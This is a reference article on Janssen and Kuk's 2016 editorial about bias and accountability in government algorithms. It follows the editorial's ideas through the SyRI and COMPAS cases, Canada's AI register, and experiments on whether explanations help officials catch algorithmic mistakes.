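# Marijn Janssen and George Kuk on the limits of big data algorithms in technocratic governance

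## What did Janssen and Kuk argue in 2016?

In *The challenges and limits of big data algorithms in technocratic governance* (2016), Marijn Janssen and George Kuk argued that the algorithms governments increasingly use for routine decisions, from tax assessments to traffic fines, can carry bias and political choices. They also argued that constant change makes it hard to hold anyone to account for these algorithms, and that opening them to view does not always help people understand them. The piece is an editorial in the journal *Government Information Quarterly* (volume 33, issue 3, pages 371–377).

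Janssen is a professor of ICT (information and communication technology) and governance at Delft University of Technology. He works on digital government, open data and emerging technologies, according to the AMS Institute's profile *Marijn Janssen*. Kuk, a psychologist by training according to Manchester Metropolitan University's *Professor George Kuk*, was then at Nottingham Trent University, whose page *George Kuk* lists him as Professor of Innovation and Entrepreneurship. The two had written together since 2005, mostly about electronic government.

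The journal began in 1973 as *Government Publications Review* and shifted its focus to digital government around 2002, according to *Reflections on the nature of digital government research* (2025) by Janssen, Zhang and colleagues. Janssen signed himself as the journal's co-editor in *ToC*, a March 2016 message to an open-government mailing list. The bibliography dblp lists the editorial first in the July 2016 issue. Janssen and Kuk's abstract describes an argument and some avenues for research but mentions no new data. The account below is based on that abstract and on works that cite the editorial, not on the editorial's full text.

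### Algorithms, big data and technocratic governance

An algorithm here means a defined procedure that a computer runs to turn data into a result such as a score, a ranking or a decision. Lucas Introna of Lancaster University gives the programmers' definition, which is a set of instructions for solving a well-defined problem. His example in *Algorithms, Governance, and Governmentality* (2016) is a sorting routine that compares each neighbouring pair in a list, swaps the two if they are in the wrong order, and goes through the list again until nothing needs swapping. A person could do this with pencil and paper, but the work is so repetitive that people give it to a machine.

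London's congestion charge, which Introna mentions among the algorithms that already regulate people, works on the same principle across a city. Cameras photograph the number plates of cars in the centre, software reads the plates, and a computer checks them against a list of those whose drivers have paid. If it finds no match, the owner gets a penalty notice. The plate readings are also a modest case of big data, meaning large, varied and fast-changing data that organisations often reuse for new purposes. A record of which cars went where, gathered to bill drivers, could also help the police trace a suspect.

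Technocratic governance is a way of thinking about government. Janssen and Kuk's definition (pages 371–372) appears in UBC Wiki's *Course:LIBR559A/Janssen, M., & Kuk, G. (2016)*, a summary by Elizabeth Moyer, a student, for a University of British Columbia course. By this definition, people who govern technocratically assume that they can break complex social problems into "neatly defined, structured and well-scoped problems". They expect algorithms to solve these problems and believe that "political realities play no role" in them.

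A computer can identify which of today's number plates belong to drivers who have not paid the charge for driving in central London. Before it could do so, somebody had to draw the boundary of the zone, set the charge and decide on the exemptions. These were political decisions in a dispute about who may use the streets and at what price. Introna's programmers need a well-defined problem before they can write anything. The technocrat, in Janssen and Kuk's sense, believes that society comes already divided into such problems.

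### The argument, step by step

Janssen and Kuk begin with what they call "mundane but mission-critical tasks", the routine work that an administration must get right. They write that algorithms "seldom operate on their own" in this work. Whether an algorithm does good or harm depends on how people capture the data, process them and use the result. In the London example, the software can misread a muddy number plate, the vehicle register may still list the previous owner, or a clerk may approve every penalty without checking it. Each of these produces a wrong bill even if the matching procedure is flawless, so an audit of that procedure alone would not find the problem.

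Algorithms also affect one another, since the output of one often becomes the input of the next. De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen cite the editorial for this point in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* (2022). They add that the data come from many sources and have their own biases.

Janssen and Kuk argue that as algorithms become more autonomous and less visible, people find it harder to detect them and to check whether they are impartial. Autonomy here means that the system acts without an official approving each case. Introna raises nearly the same two worries, that algorithms are inscrutable and that they run automatically in the background. To illustrate inscrutability, he notes that Windows Vista reportedly had fifty million lines of code, more than anyone could fully check. Checking for impartiality is harder still, because it requires a comparison. A driver can tell that her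 own fine was wrong, but to find out whether the system treats drivers from her district worse than others, she would also need data on everyone else's fines.

Janssen and Kuk argue that such a comparison might reveal that algorithms introduce unintended bias, reinforce past discrimination, favour a political orientation, or reinforce unwanted practices.

Introna's main case shows how the unintended kind arises. About 3,500 higher education institutions used Turnitin, a program that checks student essays for plagiarism by searching for runs of consecutive characters that also occur in its database. A fluent writer can reword a copied passage until no long run survives, while a student writing in a second language often cannot. The program therefore catches clumsy copiers more readily than skilful ones, and non-native speakers may come under suspicion more often. Introna presents this as a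 potential outcome, which he inferred from published text-matching methods and some preliminary experiments because Turnitin keeps its algorithm secret. He did not count how many students of each kind it flagged.

Past discrimination can also enter an algorithm through the records it learns from. If inspectors spent years checking one neighbourhood more closely than the rest, they will have recorded more offences there. An algorithm that learns from those records will send inspectors back to the same streets, where they will find more offences, and the new records will seem to confirm the old ones.

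Unlike these two, political favour can be deliberate. According to the UBC Wiki summary, Janssen and Kuk note that algorithms are open to abuse (page 373) and that governments and other organisations can exploit the lack of transparency for their own gain (page 374). All of these are claims about what can happen, and Janssen and Kuk give no figures in the abstract for how often it does.

Accountability for a biased result means that an identifiable person or body has a duty to explain the decision and bear its consequences. An algorithm can do neither, so when Janssen and Kuk write of holding algorithms accountable, they must mean finding the people who can. They think this is difficult because the technology, data, staff and policy priorities around the algorithm keep changing.

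A driver who appeals in June against a penalty from March may find that the supplier has since updated the plate reader, the transport authority has revised the list of exemptions, and the engineer who decided how blurred a photograph could be has left. Each can truthfully say that the system that made the mistake is not the one they answer for. Introna quotes the programmer Ellen Ullman, who makes a similar point that the longer a system runs and the more programmers work on it, the less any one of them understands it. An office that archived every version of its software together with the data could still reconstruct the March decision. Doing so takes money and foresight, which is perhaps why Janssen and Kuk call the task difficult rather than impossible.

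Janssen and Kuk add another source of change, "the clashes between new and old institutional logics". An institutional logic is a settled set of assumptions within an organisation about what it is for and how it should work. A caseworker who learned to weigh each family's circumstances and an analyst who ranks families by score will disagree about what a proper decision looks like even before they examine any errors, and keeping better archives would not resolve that disagreement.

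Janssen and Kuk warn against treating publication of the algorithm as a cure for these problems, because openness and transparency "do not necessarily improve understanding". They do not oppose disclosure itself. Introna similarly thinks openness is important, but he worries that people who study only the code will credit it with too much and overlook the practice in which it sits. In a later article with de Bruijn and Warnier, Janssen extended the doubt from disclosure to explanation.

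### Imperceptibility, materiality and governmentality

Janssen and Kuk propose that researchers go beyond reading the code and study three aspects of how algorithms work, which they call imperceptibility, materiality and governmentality.

Imperceptibility ordinarily means that something escapes notice. It goes further than opacity, which means that people cannot tell how an algorithm reaches its results. A driver who receives an unexplained penalty notice at least knows that some system produced it. An applicant whose file goes unread because a program ranked it last may never learn that there was a ranking. If he doesn't, he won't complain, and an agency that relies on complaints to find its mistakes won't discover this one.

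Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote a useful account of materiality in the same year. An algorithm in a textbook is an abstract description. Before it can affect anyone, a programmer has to turn it into code, and somebody has to run that code on a particular computer with a particular network connection. In *Algorithms and their others*, Dourish argues that these physical circumstances critically shape the algorithm's effect.

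His best example is nuclear weapons design. Test-ban treaties keep the nuclear powers from detonating new designs, so their engineers test by simulation. Faster computers let them run simulations that were impractical before, and so explore new designs, even though the simulation algorithm has not changed. Similarly, trying every possible password was once hopeless but is now trivial against simple systems.

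The same holds in an office. A rule for flagging doubtful benefit claims matters little if an agency runs it once a year on a sample. If the agency buys enough computing power to run the same rule every night on every claimant, it has created a surveillance system.

Dourish also shows how hard it can be to find the algorithm in a working system. Most of a program's code does housekeeping, such as reading files, checking for errors and keeping logs, and the steps of the algorithm may be scattered among it. Sometimes the steps are also spread across machines. For example, the internet's rule for avoiding congestion governs the computers at both ends of a connection, which quite possibly run undisclosed code from two different organisations.

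This is Dourish's account, and Janssen and Kuk may not have meant exactly the same thing. He focuses here mainly on hardware and software, while they list people and data alongside technologies and systems, so their sense of materiality is probably wider.

Governmentality is the French philosopher Michel Foucault's term for governing people by shaping how they see and conduct themselves. Introna quotes Foucault's formula, the "conduct of conduct", and applies the idea to Turnitin. The program gives each essay a colour and a similarity index, the percentage of its text that matches something in the database. The colour is green up to 24 percent and red from 75 percent.

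This number can change behaviour without anyone issuing an order. One student with a score of 57 percent asked an online forum whether to expect trouble. Others paid Turnitin's sister service $7.95 a paper to check their work before they handed it in. A political science professor let his students see their reports and called them partners in policing their own work. Introna argues that students eventually come to think of good writing as writing that the software cannot match to anything, which is a different aim from learning a subject. His evidence is a handful of forum posts, testimonials and published remarks, which show that some students reacted this way but not how many.

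Janssen and Kuk seem to use Foucault with a different emphasis from Introna's. According to the UBC Wiki summary, they draw on him (pages 375–376) to show how algorithms wield power over individuals through government agencies and institutions, which sounds more like pressure from above. Introna warns against treating algorithms as powerful in themselves, and he sees the students who check their own essays as taking part in the governing. The two views are compatible, but a researcher following Janssen and Kuk would study the agency, while one following Introna would study the people whose habits have changed.

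### Curation, and who should do it

Janssen and Kuk write that the purpose of studying these three aspects is to deal better with the challenges in "the curatorial practice of data and algorithm". Curation is the ongoing human work of selecting, cleaning, combining and adjusting data and algorithms.

According to the UBC Wiki summary, Janssen and Kuk illustrate their argument with Facebook's list of trending topics (page 375). Facebook had hired human curators who could use algorithms to promote topics, so the list was not just a mechanical count of what people were discussing.

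Government data need curators too, whatever their job titles. People must keep deciding which registers to join, which odd records to discard as errors and when to adjust a threshold. This matters for accountability because an agency that records who makes these choices knows whom to question when a result goes wrong.

As a remedy, Janssen and Kuk want users to "co-create alongside with expert practitioners" in design, software development and machine learning (page 376, again as the student's summary quotes them). In machine learning, a computer infers patterns from past examples instead of following rules that people wrote. They contrast this "socially inclusive innovation approach" with the narrower way security engineers tend to work, which is to build technical fixes and publicly disclose known attacks.

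It is less clear whether "user" means the official who reads the score or the citizen affected by it, and the two may want opposite things from the same program. De Bruijn and colleagues later made the idea more concrete and called it negotiated algorithms. The public and interested parties would try to agree on which variables an algorithm uses, which decisions it should and should not make, and how people stay in control. De Bruijn and colleagues concede that such strategies can be slow and expensive and may not work.

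If algorithms change as continually as Janssen and Kuk believe, a design that a panel of citizens approves in January may no longer exist by the autumn. Co-creation would therefore have to continue for as long as the system runs, and users would have to share in the curation as well as the original design.

Janssen and Kuk still want governments to be able to use algorithms, though they criticise the belief that politics has no part in such systems. They close their abstract by proposing research on how to harness the "merits and utilities" of a computational form of technocratic governance.

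## Why might openness fail to make an algorithm accountable?

Janssen and Kuk express their doubt about openness in only a few words of their abstract. Six years later, Janssen set it out at length with Hans de Bruijn and Martijn Warnier, both also at Delft. They discuss explainable AI, methods meant to let people understand why an AI system gave a particular result. De Bruijn and colleagues judge these methods by whether they give the general public insight, which is a harder test than whether a specialist can follow them.

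How hard a system is to explain depends on its design. A program made of business rules, which are if-then rules written by people, can list the rules it used in order. A machine-learning system has no such list, so engineers usually have to build a second, simpler model that imitates it, and experts then have to interpret that model.

### Seven obstacles to explanation

De Bruijn and colleagues list seven challenges, which come down to four causes.

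One reason is that most people lack the expertise to judge whether a decision was fair, even after someone has explained it to them. They also want to know about their own case, and a defendant who asks why he got a high risk score can't easily compare himself with others whose circumstances differ. Explaining decisions one at a time can also hide a pattern across them. In Britain, software helped to decide which visa applications needed closer scrutiny, and critics feared that it would create a fast lane for white applicants. An officer might give an acceptable explanation for each decision even if the software favoured white applicants overall.

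Whoever explains an algorithm has to decide what to leave out. A developer can truthfully say that a tool ignores race without mentioning that other variables in the data carry much of the same information. The explanation may also differ from the program an agency runs. De Bruijn and colleagues ask how anyone outside the agency could tell, and they see no answer except regular audits.

Third, openness may fail because of the changes and interactions Janssen and Kuk described. These can soon make an explanation out of date, and even the experts may not know what changed.

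The last cause is the kind of problem that governments want to solve. Many are what planners call wicked problems, in which the facts are ambiguous and people disagree about what a good outcome would be. An algorithm gives one answer where several are defensible, so explaining how it reached that answer won't satisfy someone who wanted a different one.

De Bruijn and colleagues go further and write that "it is impossible to explain something ambiguous". That seems too strong. An agency can explain that it had two defensible options and why it chose one, though it can't expect the explanation to end the argument. De Bruijn and colleagues also chose their three cases because each illustrated a failure to explain, so the cases can't show how often explanation succeeds.

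### Full disclosure with a choice left over

Simple arithmetic can show the point about contested problems without relying on those cases. Suppose a court uses a tool that flags defendants who are likely to reoffend, and publishes all its code, data and results. The tool has assessed 100 people from the north side of a city, of whom 50 reoffend, and 100 from the south side, of whom 20 do. It is equally reliable for both groups, because in each one 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend, and 10 percent of those it doesn't flag do.

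These figures determine how many people the tool must flag. If *f* is the share of a group that the tool flags and *b* is the share who reoffend, then 0.6*f* + 0.1(1 − *f*) = *b*, so *f* = 2*b* − 0.2. The tool must therefore flag 80 people on the north side and 20 on the south side.

| | North side | South side |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffend | 48 | 12 |
| Flagged, do not reoffend | 32 | 8 |
| Not flagged, reoffend | 2 | 8 |
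| Not flagged, do not reoffend | 18 | 72 |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

A judge and a north-side resident who has stayed out of trouble can both read the same published table correctly and disagree about whether the tool is fair. The judge can call it fair because a flag means the same thing wherever a defendant lives, while the resident can object that people like her were more than six times as likely to be flagged as their counterparts in the south.

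The court could try to satisfy both. To bring the north side's rate of wrongful flags down to 10 percent, the tool would have to flag no more than 5 of the 50 people there who don't reoffend. If a flag still has to mean a 60 percent risk, the tool could flag only about a dozen people in total, and it would miss more than 40 of the 50 who do reoffend. Somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable, and they can't find the answer by reading the code.

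COMPAS is a commercial tool that predicts reoffending in the United States. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica objected that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high-risk label. The company answered that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. De Bruijn and colleagues use the case to show that leaving race out of the data produced a false objectivity. They also note that the algorithm was proprietary and closed to public scrutiny. Publishing it would have ended the secrecy but not the dispute over which kind of error matters more. That dispute, however, required data on who got which score and who reoffended.

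### SyRI, and what the court could not find out

De Bruijn and colleagues also use the example of SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*), which Dutch authorities used to look for benefit, allowance and tax fraud. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax administration, asked the minister for social affairs to link their files. The law allowed 17 categories of data. Software compared the linked files with a risk model, which gave points for each indicator it found and more points for rarer ones. Parliament had heard a few examples of indicators, such as a person having several lock-up garages and registering several vehicles in a short time. Anyone whose points reached a preset cut-off became a potential hit. Analysts then removed false hits, and the minister could issue a risk report marking the person as worth investigating. The law did not require anyone to tell that person.

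The authorities used SyRI only in what they called problem districts. Residents of two Rotterdam neighbourhoods protested in early 2019, and the mayor ended the project there because he doubted its legal basis, according to Privacy First, one of the organisations that took the Dutch state to court.

De Bruijn and colleagues argue that it was possible to explain how SyRI selected people, and that society still objected because anyone could come under suspicion. The Hague District Court's February 2020 judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), makes it hard to accept that the selection could be explained. The state told the judges that SyRI used "a simple decision tree", a series of yes-or-no questions, but would not disclose the model because, it said, citizens could then adapt their behaviour to it. Even after hearing both sides and reading the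 legislation, the judges found that they could not check the state's description. The protesters in Rotterdam could not have been rejecting an explanation of the risk model, because the state had not given one.

The court ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to respect for private life, because the use of the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". People could not defend themselves against a risk report they did not know about, and no one could check whether the model linked people to fraud because of a low income or an immigrant background. No independent body reviewed projects beforehand. A steering group advised on them, but its advice was not binding and its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

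The Hague District Court objected to the lack of insight into the model "or at least" the lack of legal safeguards to make up for it. It did not rule that governments must publish their algorithms, and it declined to order the state to disclose the risk models. It accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere with privacy, and it did not condemn risk profiles as such. The government announced in April 2020 that it did not plan to appeal, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*.

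De Bruijn and colleagues may still be right, since residents who resented the state for searching only poor districts might have resented SyRI just as much if its model had been published. But the case can't show this, because the model was never published. It is better evidence that secrecy prevents accountability, and that a system that has to stay partly secret needs outside checks.

### What explanations do to trust

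De Bruijn and colleagues predict that when a decision is politically charged and matters a great deal to the person, the public will tend to distrust even a good explanation. The SyRI case could not test this prediction, but experiments can. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen of Utrecht University tested explanations for two such decisions. In one scenario the government refuses a visa, which leaves the official little discretion, and in the other it suspects someone of welfare fraud, which leaves the official a good deal. He separated two aspects of transparency that people often conflate, accessibility (whether outsiders can access the algorithm) and explainability (whether they get reasons they can understand).

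Explainability had the stronger effect on trust, and some of this effect extended to the human official as well as the algorithm. Grimmelikhuijsen concluded that access alone is not enough to foster trust, which is close to what Janssen and Kuk had said about openness. His result on explanations challenges the 2022 paper, because explanations raised trust in the very kind of decision where the paper predicts they will fail. However, the effects were not equally robust in both scenarios. Someone reading about an invented visa refusal also has less reason to look for flaws in the explanation than someone whose own visa is at stake.

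Fang, Zhou and Chen (2025), in *A Replication of "Explaining Why the Computer Says No"*, again found that explainability raised trust. They found that accessibility mattered too, so the case for explanation is more settled than the case against relying on access alone.

*Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) reports two further experiments, on a system that the police use to give citizens recommendations. The experiments compared different kinds of explanation. One kind, tested on 1,005 people, gave specific instructions for getting the outcome the citizen wanted. Explanations of any form increased both trust and behaviour that depends on trust. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues suggest, however, that people may be responding to a government's effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

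If so, trust is a poor measure of accountability. An agency could raise trust with a friendly but uninformative explanation, and reassured citizens are less likely to appeal wrong decisions.

### What disclosure provides in Canada

Some governments have made disclosure routine by publishing algorithm registers, which list the systems they use. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines what the register's entries for all 409 systems cover and what they leave out.

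Outsiders can learn a good deal from the register. Das and colleagues used it to work out that 86 percent of the systems are for government employees rather than the public, that about a fifth use personal information, and that Microsoft is the vendor for 46. But nearly a quarter of the entries don't specify the data used, and entries rarely cover how staff learn to interpret a system's output or what they should do when it is wrong. The border agency's name-matching tool, which flags high-risk travellers, draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed. Its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags, so a traveller can't learn whether a flag means a second look at her passport or a mandatory interrogation.

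The register may omit some systems altogether. The immigration department's Chinook, which condenses visa files so that officers can decide faster, is not listed under that name. The department maintains that Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel and not AI. Whoever defines AI for a register also decides what the public can find in it, which is a political choice of the kind Janssen and Kuk had in mind. Das and colleagues read the register's descriptions but did not observe the systems in use, so they can report that it omits how well officers are trained, but they can't assess the training itself.

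In *Is This Not Enough?*, much of the same team (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) then compared the official documents on Canada's triage of temporary visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit. The system sorts applications by complexity and automatically approves some people's eligibility. It never refuses anyone, and officers make the final decision.

This system is unusually explainable on paper. Reviewers at Canada's National Research Council praised its decision tree for transparency. They also suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain. The department's published impact assessment contains 65 questions about risk, though only nine require a long written answer. It mentions bias tests and audit trails but repeatedly notes that much of this material is not public. It rates the effect on people's rights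 and freedoms as "little to no impact".

The applicants saw none of this clarity. One person said Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although he had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for a layover of about four hours. Others compared bank balances and family ties to guess what officers wanted, or used one another's waiting times to correct the official estimate. People were planning around job offers, and one pregnant woman hoped her parents could arrive before the birth.

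This evidence about algorithms is weaker than it looks. People with a puzzling refusal are more likely to post than people who got a visa, and posts about temporary visas made up only about 5 percent of those collected. More importantly, officers wrote the refusals, so much of what baffled these applicants was a human decision that came with a generic letter. Publishing the whole decision tree would not have told the man in transit how much money was enough.

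### Explaining decisions, negotiating algorithms and outside review

The same reasoning is behind de Bruijn and colleagues' first alternative, which is to explain the decision instead of the algorithm. A judge who relies on a risk score would have to give reasons that justify the verdict without simply citing the score. In their account of the American courts, judges had to justify ignoring the tool but not following it. Under the proposal, they would have to justify either choice.

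Openness would take officials' time, and agencies often buy the software to save that time. An official can also always make up plausible reasons for a result the computer suggested, and the person who gets the decision letter can't tell. The experiment in *Will Algorithms Blind People?* (2020) found that understanding a decision doesn't guarantee that officials will spot its errors.

De Bruijn and colleagues favour a version of Janssen and Kuk's co-creation in which the algorithm is negotiated with the people it affects. This directly addresses the question left open in the table above, because residents of both sides of the city could argue about which errors the court should tolerate. The process would be slow and would rely on people who often have little time for meetings, such as defendants or benefit claimants. The two sides might also never agree if their dispute is about values.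 Even then, the court would have to state its choice publicly and attach a name to it, which would give residents more than a published program would.

Independent review means giving regulators the power to audit algorithms, or setting up committees that can challenge the developers and users inside an agency. It best addresses the Dutch state's worry about fraudsters, because an inspector can examine a secret model without publishing it. A government would have to pay scarce specialists and accept delays, and citizens would have to trust the inspector instead of checking the model themselves. De Bruijn and colleagues also suggest running a competing algorithm, trained on separately collected data, and handing the case to a human when the two disagree. The government would then have to pay for two systems, and both may be wrong.

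De Bruijn and colleagues had not tested any of these strategies, but other researchers at Delft partly tested public involvement. For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) worked with an unnamed Dutch city on one entry in its algorithm register. The entry was for Avola, a program that applies welfare law through business rules and helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for benefits. Avola should have been an easy case, because people wrote the rules and lawyers checked them.

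The study's eight participants were four city employees, two members of a municipal ombudsman's staff, and two people from civil society organisations. Six joined the mapping workshops, where they were given a large printed diagram, based mainly on the register, of Avola and the bodies around it, and marked what was missing or unclear. The researchers then used the marked-up diagrams to trace how a claimant might wrongly lose benefits and fail to get them back.

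Outsiders quickly found gaps in the register. It recorded that the city had assessed Avola's effects on fundamental rights, but not who had done so or what they found. When the city let the researchers read the assessment, they saw no evidence of rights violations, but they found that the city kept no error rate, because errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". With no count, a caseworker could correct errors one complaint at a time without anyone noticing that they had the same cause. De Troya and colleagues raised this as a possibility and did not observe it.

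The ombudsman's staff found the map least useful. They wanted to know how a citizen was affected more than how the system worked, and one of them said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". No benefit claimant took part, and the participants could examine Avola but not change it, so the trial tested scrutiny more than negotiation. The city had opened its files willingly, but it lacked the capacity to involve citizens or civil society groups in its own rights assessment, and a university research project had to bring outsiders in.

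## Do explanations help officials catch an algorithm's mistakes?

Governments that use algorithms for sensitive decisions often leave the final decision to an official, who is supposed to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues found that explanations can raise citizens' trust, but explanations are a safeguard only if they also help the official catch those mistakes. Janssen and Kuk, working with Martijn Hartog, Ricardo Matheus and Aaron Yi Ding, all at Delft, tested whether they do in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, published online in December 2020 and in print in 2022. Participants did best with an algorithm whose reasoning they could inspect, though they still missed some of its mistakes. Later experiments support the finding that explanations are not enough, but give much less support to the idea that explanations help people reject bad advice.

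### Thirty immigration cases

The team modelled its cases on the work of the Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service, which has used an automated decision system since 2010. Each case described someone who wanted asylum or a residence permit, with details such as country of origin, age, income and reasons for coming. Participants read the relevant law and then had to grant or refuse each request. They could not ask for more information. The team left out contested cases, so that every case had a correct answer.

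Participants decided cases under three conditions. Unaided, they had only the case and instructions on how to decide. With business rules, they also saw a suggestion and could look up the rules and data behind it. With machine learning, they saw a suggestion and an estimate of its certainty, but no reasons.

Half of the suggestions were wrong, and both algorithms made the same number of mistakes. The business rules failed on exceptions they did not cover and on ambiguous wording. The machine-learning system had learned from some faulty examples and missed subtle differences between cases. Participants did not know how often to expect a mistake and did not learn during the session whether their decisions were correct.

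These are the mean numbers of correct decisions out of 30:

| | Unaided | Machine learning | Business rules | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 | 22.89 |
| Experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 | 26.21 |
| All participants | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 | 24.55 |

Someone who followed every suggestion would have got about 15 cases right. Any correct decisions beyond those 15 must have come from rejecting wrong suggestions, so participants with business rules rejected at least 10.8 of the 15 wrong suggestions on average, and those with machine learning at least 9.65. The team doesn't report how many they actually rejected. It infers from the higher number of correct decisions with business rules that people spotted more mistakes with them, but people might instead have spotted equally many with both and accepted more of the good suggestions with business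 rules.

In a yes-or-no task, a system that is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss. This is useful because participants can't raise their scores just by following its suggestions more often. Those who improved must have told good suggestions from bad ones or become better at judging the cases themselves. The rules may have reminded them of the law even when the suggestion was wrong.

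The disadvantage is that no immigration service would keep such a system for long. If only one suggestion in fifty were wrong, an official might stop looking for mistakes, and this experiment can't show how many she would then miss.

### Who the participants were, and what varied

The team could not recruit enough decision-makers at the immigration service, so most participants were students on master's programmes that prepare people for government work. The team also ran the experiment with a few civil servants and saw no reason to think their results differed from the students', but there were too few civil servants to test this.

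Participants counted as "experienced" if they had applied for a Dutch residence permit themselves. This included international students, because they had needed a visa. Experienced participants therefore knew the procedure as applicants, which is different from knowing it as an official who has decided hundreds of cases.

Experienced participants did better in every condition, and the team concluded that experience helps people detect an algorithm's mistakes. But the experienced participants' lead was largest without an algorithm, at 4.00 more correct decisions, compared with 3.04 with machine learning and 2.94 with business rules. The team found no significant interaction between experience and type of support. Experienced participants seem to have been better at immigration cases generally, and the scores don't show that they were especially good at checking an algorithm.

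The number of participants is also unclear. The results contain 180 entries, 30 for each combination of experience and condition. These could come from 180 people, or from 60 people measured three times each. The team writes that it continued until it had "30 experienced and nonexperienced participants in total", which sounds more like 60 people, but its statistical analysis treats the entries as independent. If the same people worked in all three conditions, they may have learned as they went, as some participants said they did.

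A more basic problem is that the two types of algorithm differed in more than their explanations. Business rules came with reasons and machine learning came with a certainty estimate, but they also made different kinds of mistakes. A missing exception to a rule may be easier to notice than a subtle error in a learned pattern. To isolate the effect of explanation, the team would have had to give two groups the same suggestions and include the reasons for only one group.

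### Did business rules really beat machine learning?

*Will Algorithms Blind People?* reports that the three conditions differed overall, but contains no direct test of business rules against machine learning. The following calculation is this reference's own. The variance within groups, which measures how much scores differed among participants of the same kind in the same condition, was 8.33. With 60 independent entries per condition, the standard error of a difference between two conditions is

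√(8.33/60 + 8.33/60) ≈ 0.53.

Business rules led machine learning by 1.15 correct decisions, but this difference is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Dividing it by the standard error gives *t* ≈ 2.2, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time if the two conditions were equal (*p* ≈ 0.03). That is below the usual 5 percent limit, but three conditions allow three comparisons, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction therefore divides the limit by the number of comparisons, which lowers it to 1.7 percent.

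The result is borderline, though. The figure of 8.33 includes the unaided groups, whose scores varied most. Using only the variances of the two conditions being compared gives *p* ≈ 0.016, which just passes. If the same 60 people worked in all three conditions, the right test would compare each person's scores across conditions, but the published averages are not enough to do that.

Both algorithms beat unaided decisions more clearly, with *t* ≈ 2.7 for machine learning and 4.9 for business rules, and both results remain significant after the correction. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that algorithmic support helped these participants, and weaker evidence that the transparent business rules helped more than machine learning. The team advises agencies that use business rules to be reluctant to switch to machine learning, but this advice depends on the weaker evidence.

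### The same advice, with and without reasons

Later researchers have kept the algorithm the same and varied only the explanation. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people online whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Their model was 98 percent accurate, so they tampered with its inputs until it was right only half the time, as in the Dutch experiment. About half the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the model's answer.

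The researchers wanted to measure calibrated reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, so they compared each participant's first judgement with the final one. On average, participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one 0.60 times and from a right answer to a wrong one 1.00 times. The advice was no better than a coin toss and made their answers slightly worse, whereas the students in the immigration experiment had improved.

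Matschak and colleagues argue that explanations have two opposing effects. Other things being equal, participants who found the system more transparent made fewer harmful switches. But they also thought the system was more competent and more responsible for the result, and participants who thought this made more harmful switches. On balance, participants who found the system more transparent made more harmful switches.

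This doesn't establish that explanations do harm. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations, but they measured attitudes in a survey after the task, when people who had followed the system may have wanted to justify their choices. The direct comparison is much less striking, with a published correlation of only 0.105 between receiving explanations and making harmful switches, or about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over 12 cars. With 200 people, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. It is safer to conclude that explanations did not noticeably help people judge when to rely on the system.

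Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a similar result with more realistic advice, which was right 75 percent of the time. They showed 240 people photographs and specifications of used cars and asked whether each price was reasonable. Written explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points. People followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time with an explanation and 69.9 percent without one. They overrode wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time with an explanation and 40.0 percent without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

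Explanations improved overall accuracy because people followed the advice more often and the advice was usually right. There was no sign that people caught more mistakes. An agency that tracked only overall accuracy would think its officials had become better at catching them.

Some participants also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and on the specifications. Seeing these lowered the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 41.9 to 35.8 percent, even though it should have helped them notice when the system's advice was uncertain. People took agreement between the two assessments as confirmation, but Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was correct.

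None of these participants was an official, and pricing a used car has lower stakes than deciding an asylum claim. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested textual, visual and combined explanations for a predictive policing system on retired police officers and laypeople. The combined explanations raised the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions.

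### Police officers who trusted their own judgement

For *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) recruited 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing, and for each one chose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the two places. Its choice only sometimes matched what officers would normally think, for instance that suspects will flee a cash-machine robbery by the motorway. Two of the four experimental groups also received a short reason for the recommendation.

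The officers completed 294 scenarios in all. On a scale from 1 to 7, these were their average levels of trust in the recommendation:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Against officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| In line with officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Agreement with the officers' own judgement had a significant effect on trust (*p* = 0.003), but explanation did not (*p* = 0.328). The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of explanation, as the margin of error runs from a slight fall in trust to a rise of 0.4 points. The explanations were only a sentence or so long, and fuller ones might have persuaded more officers.

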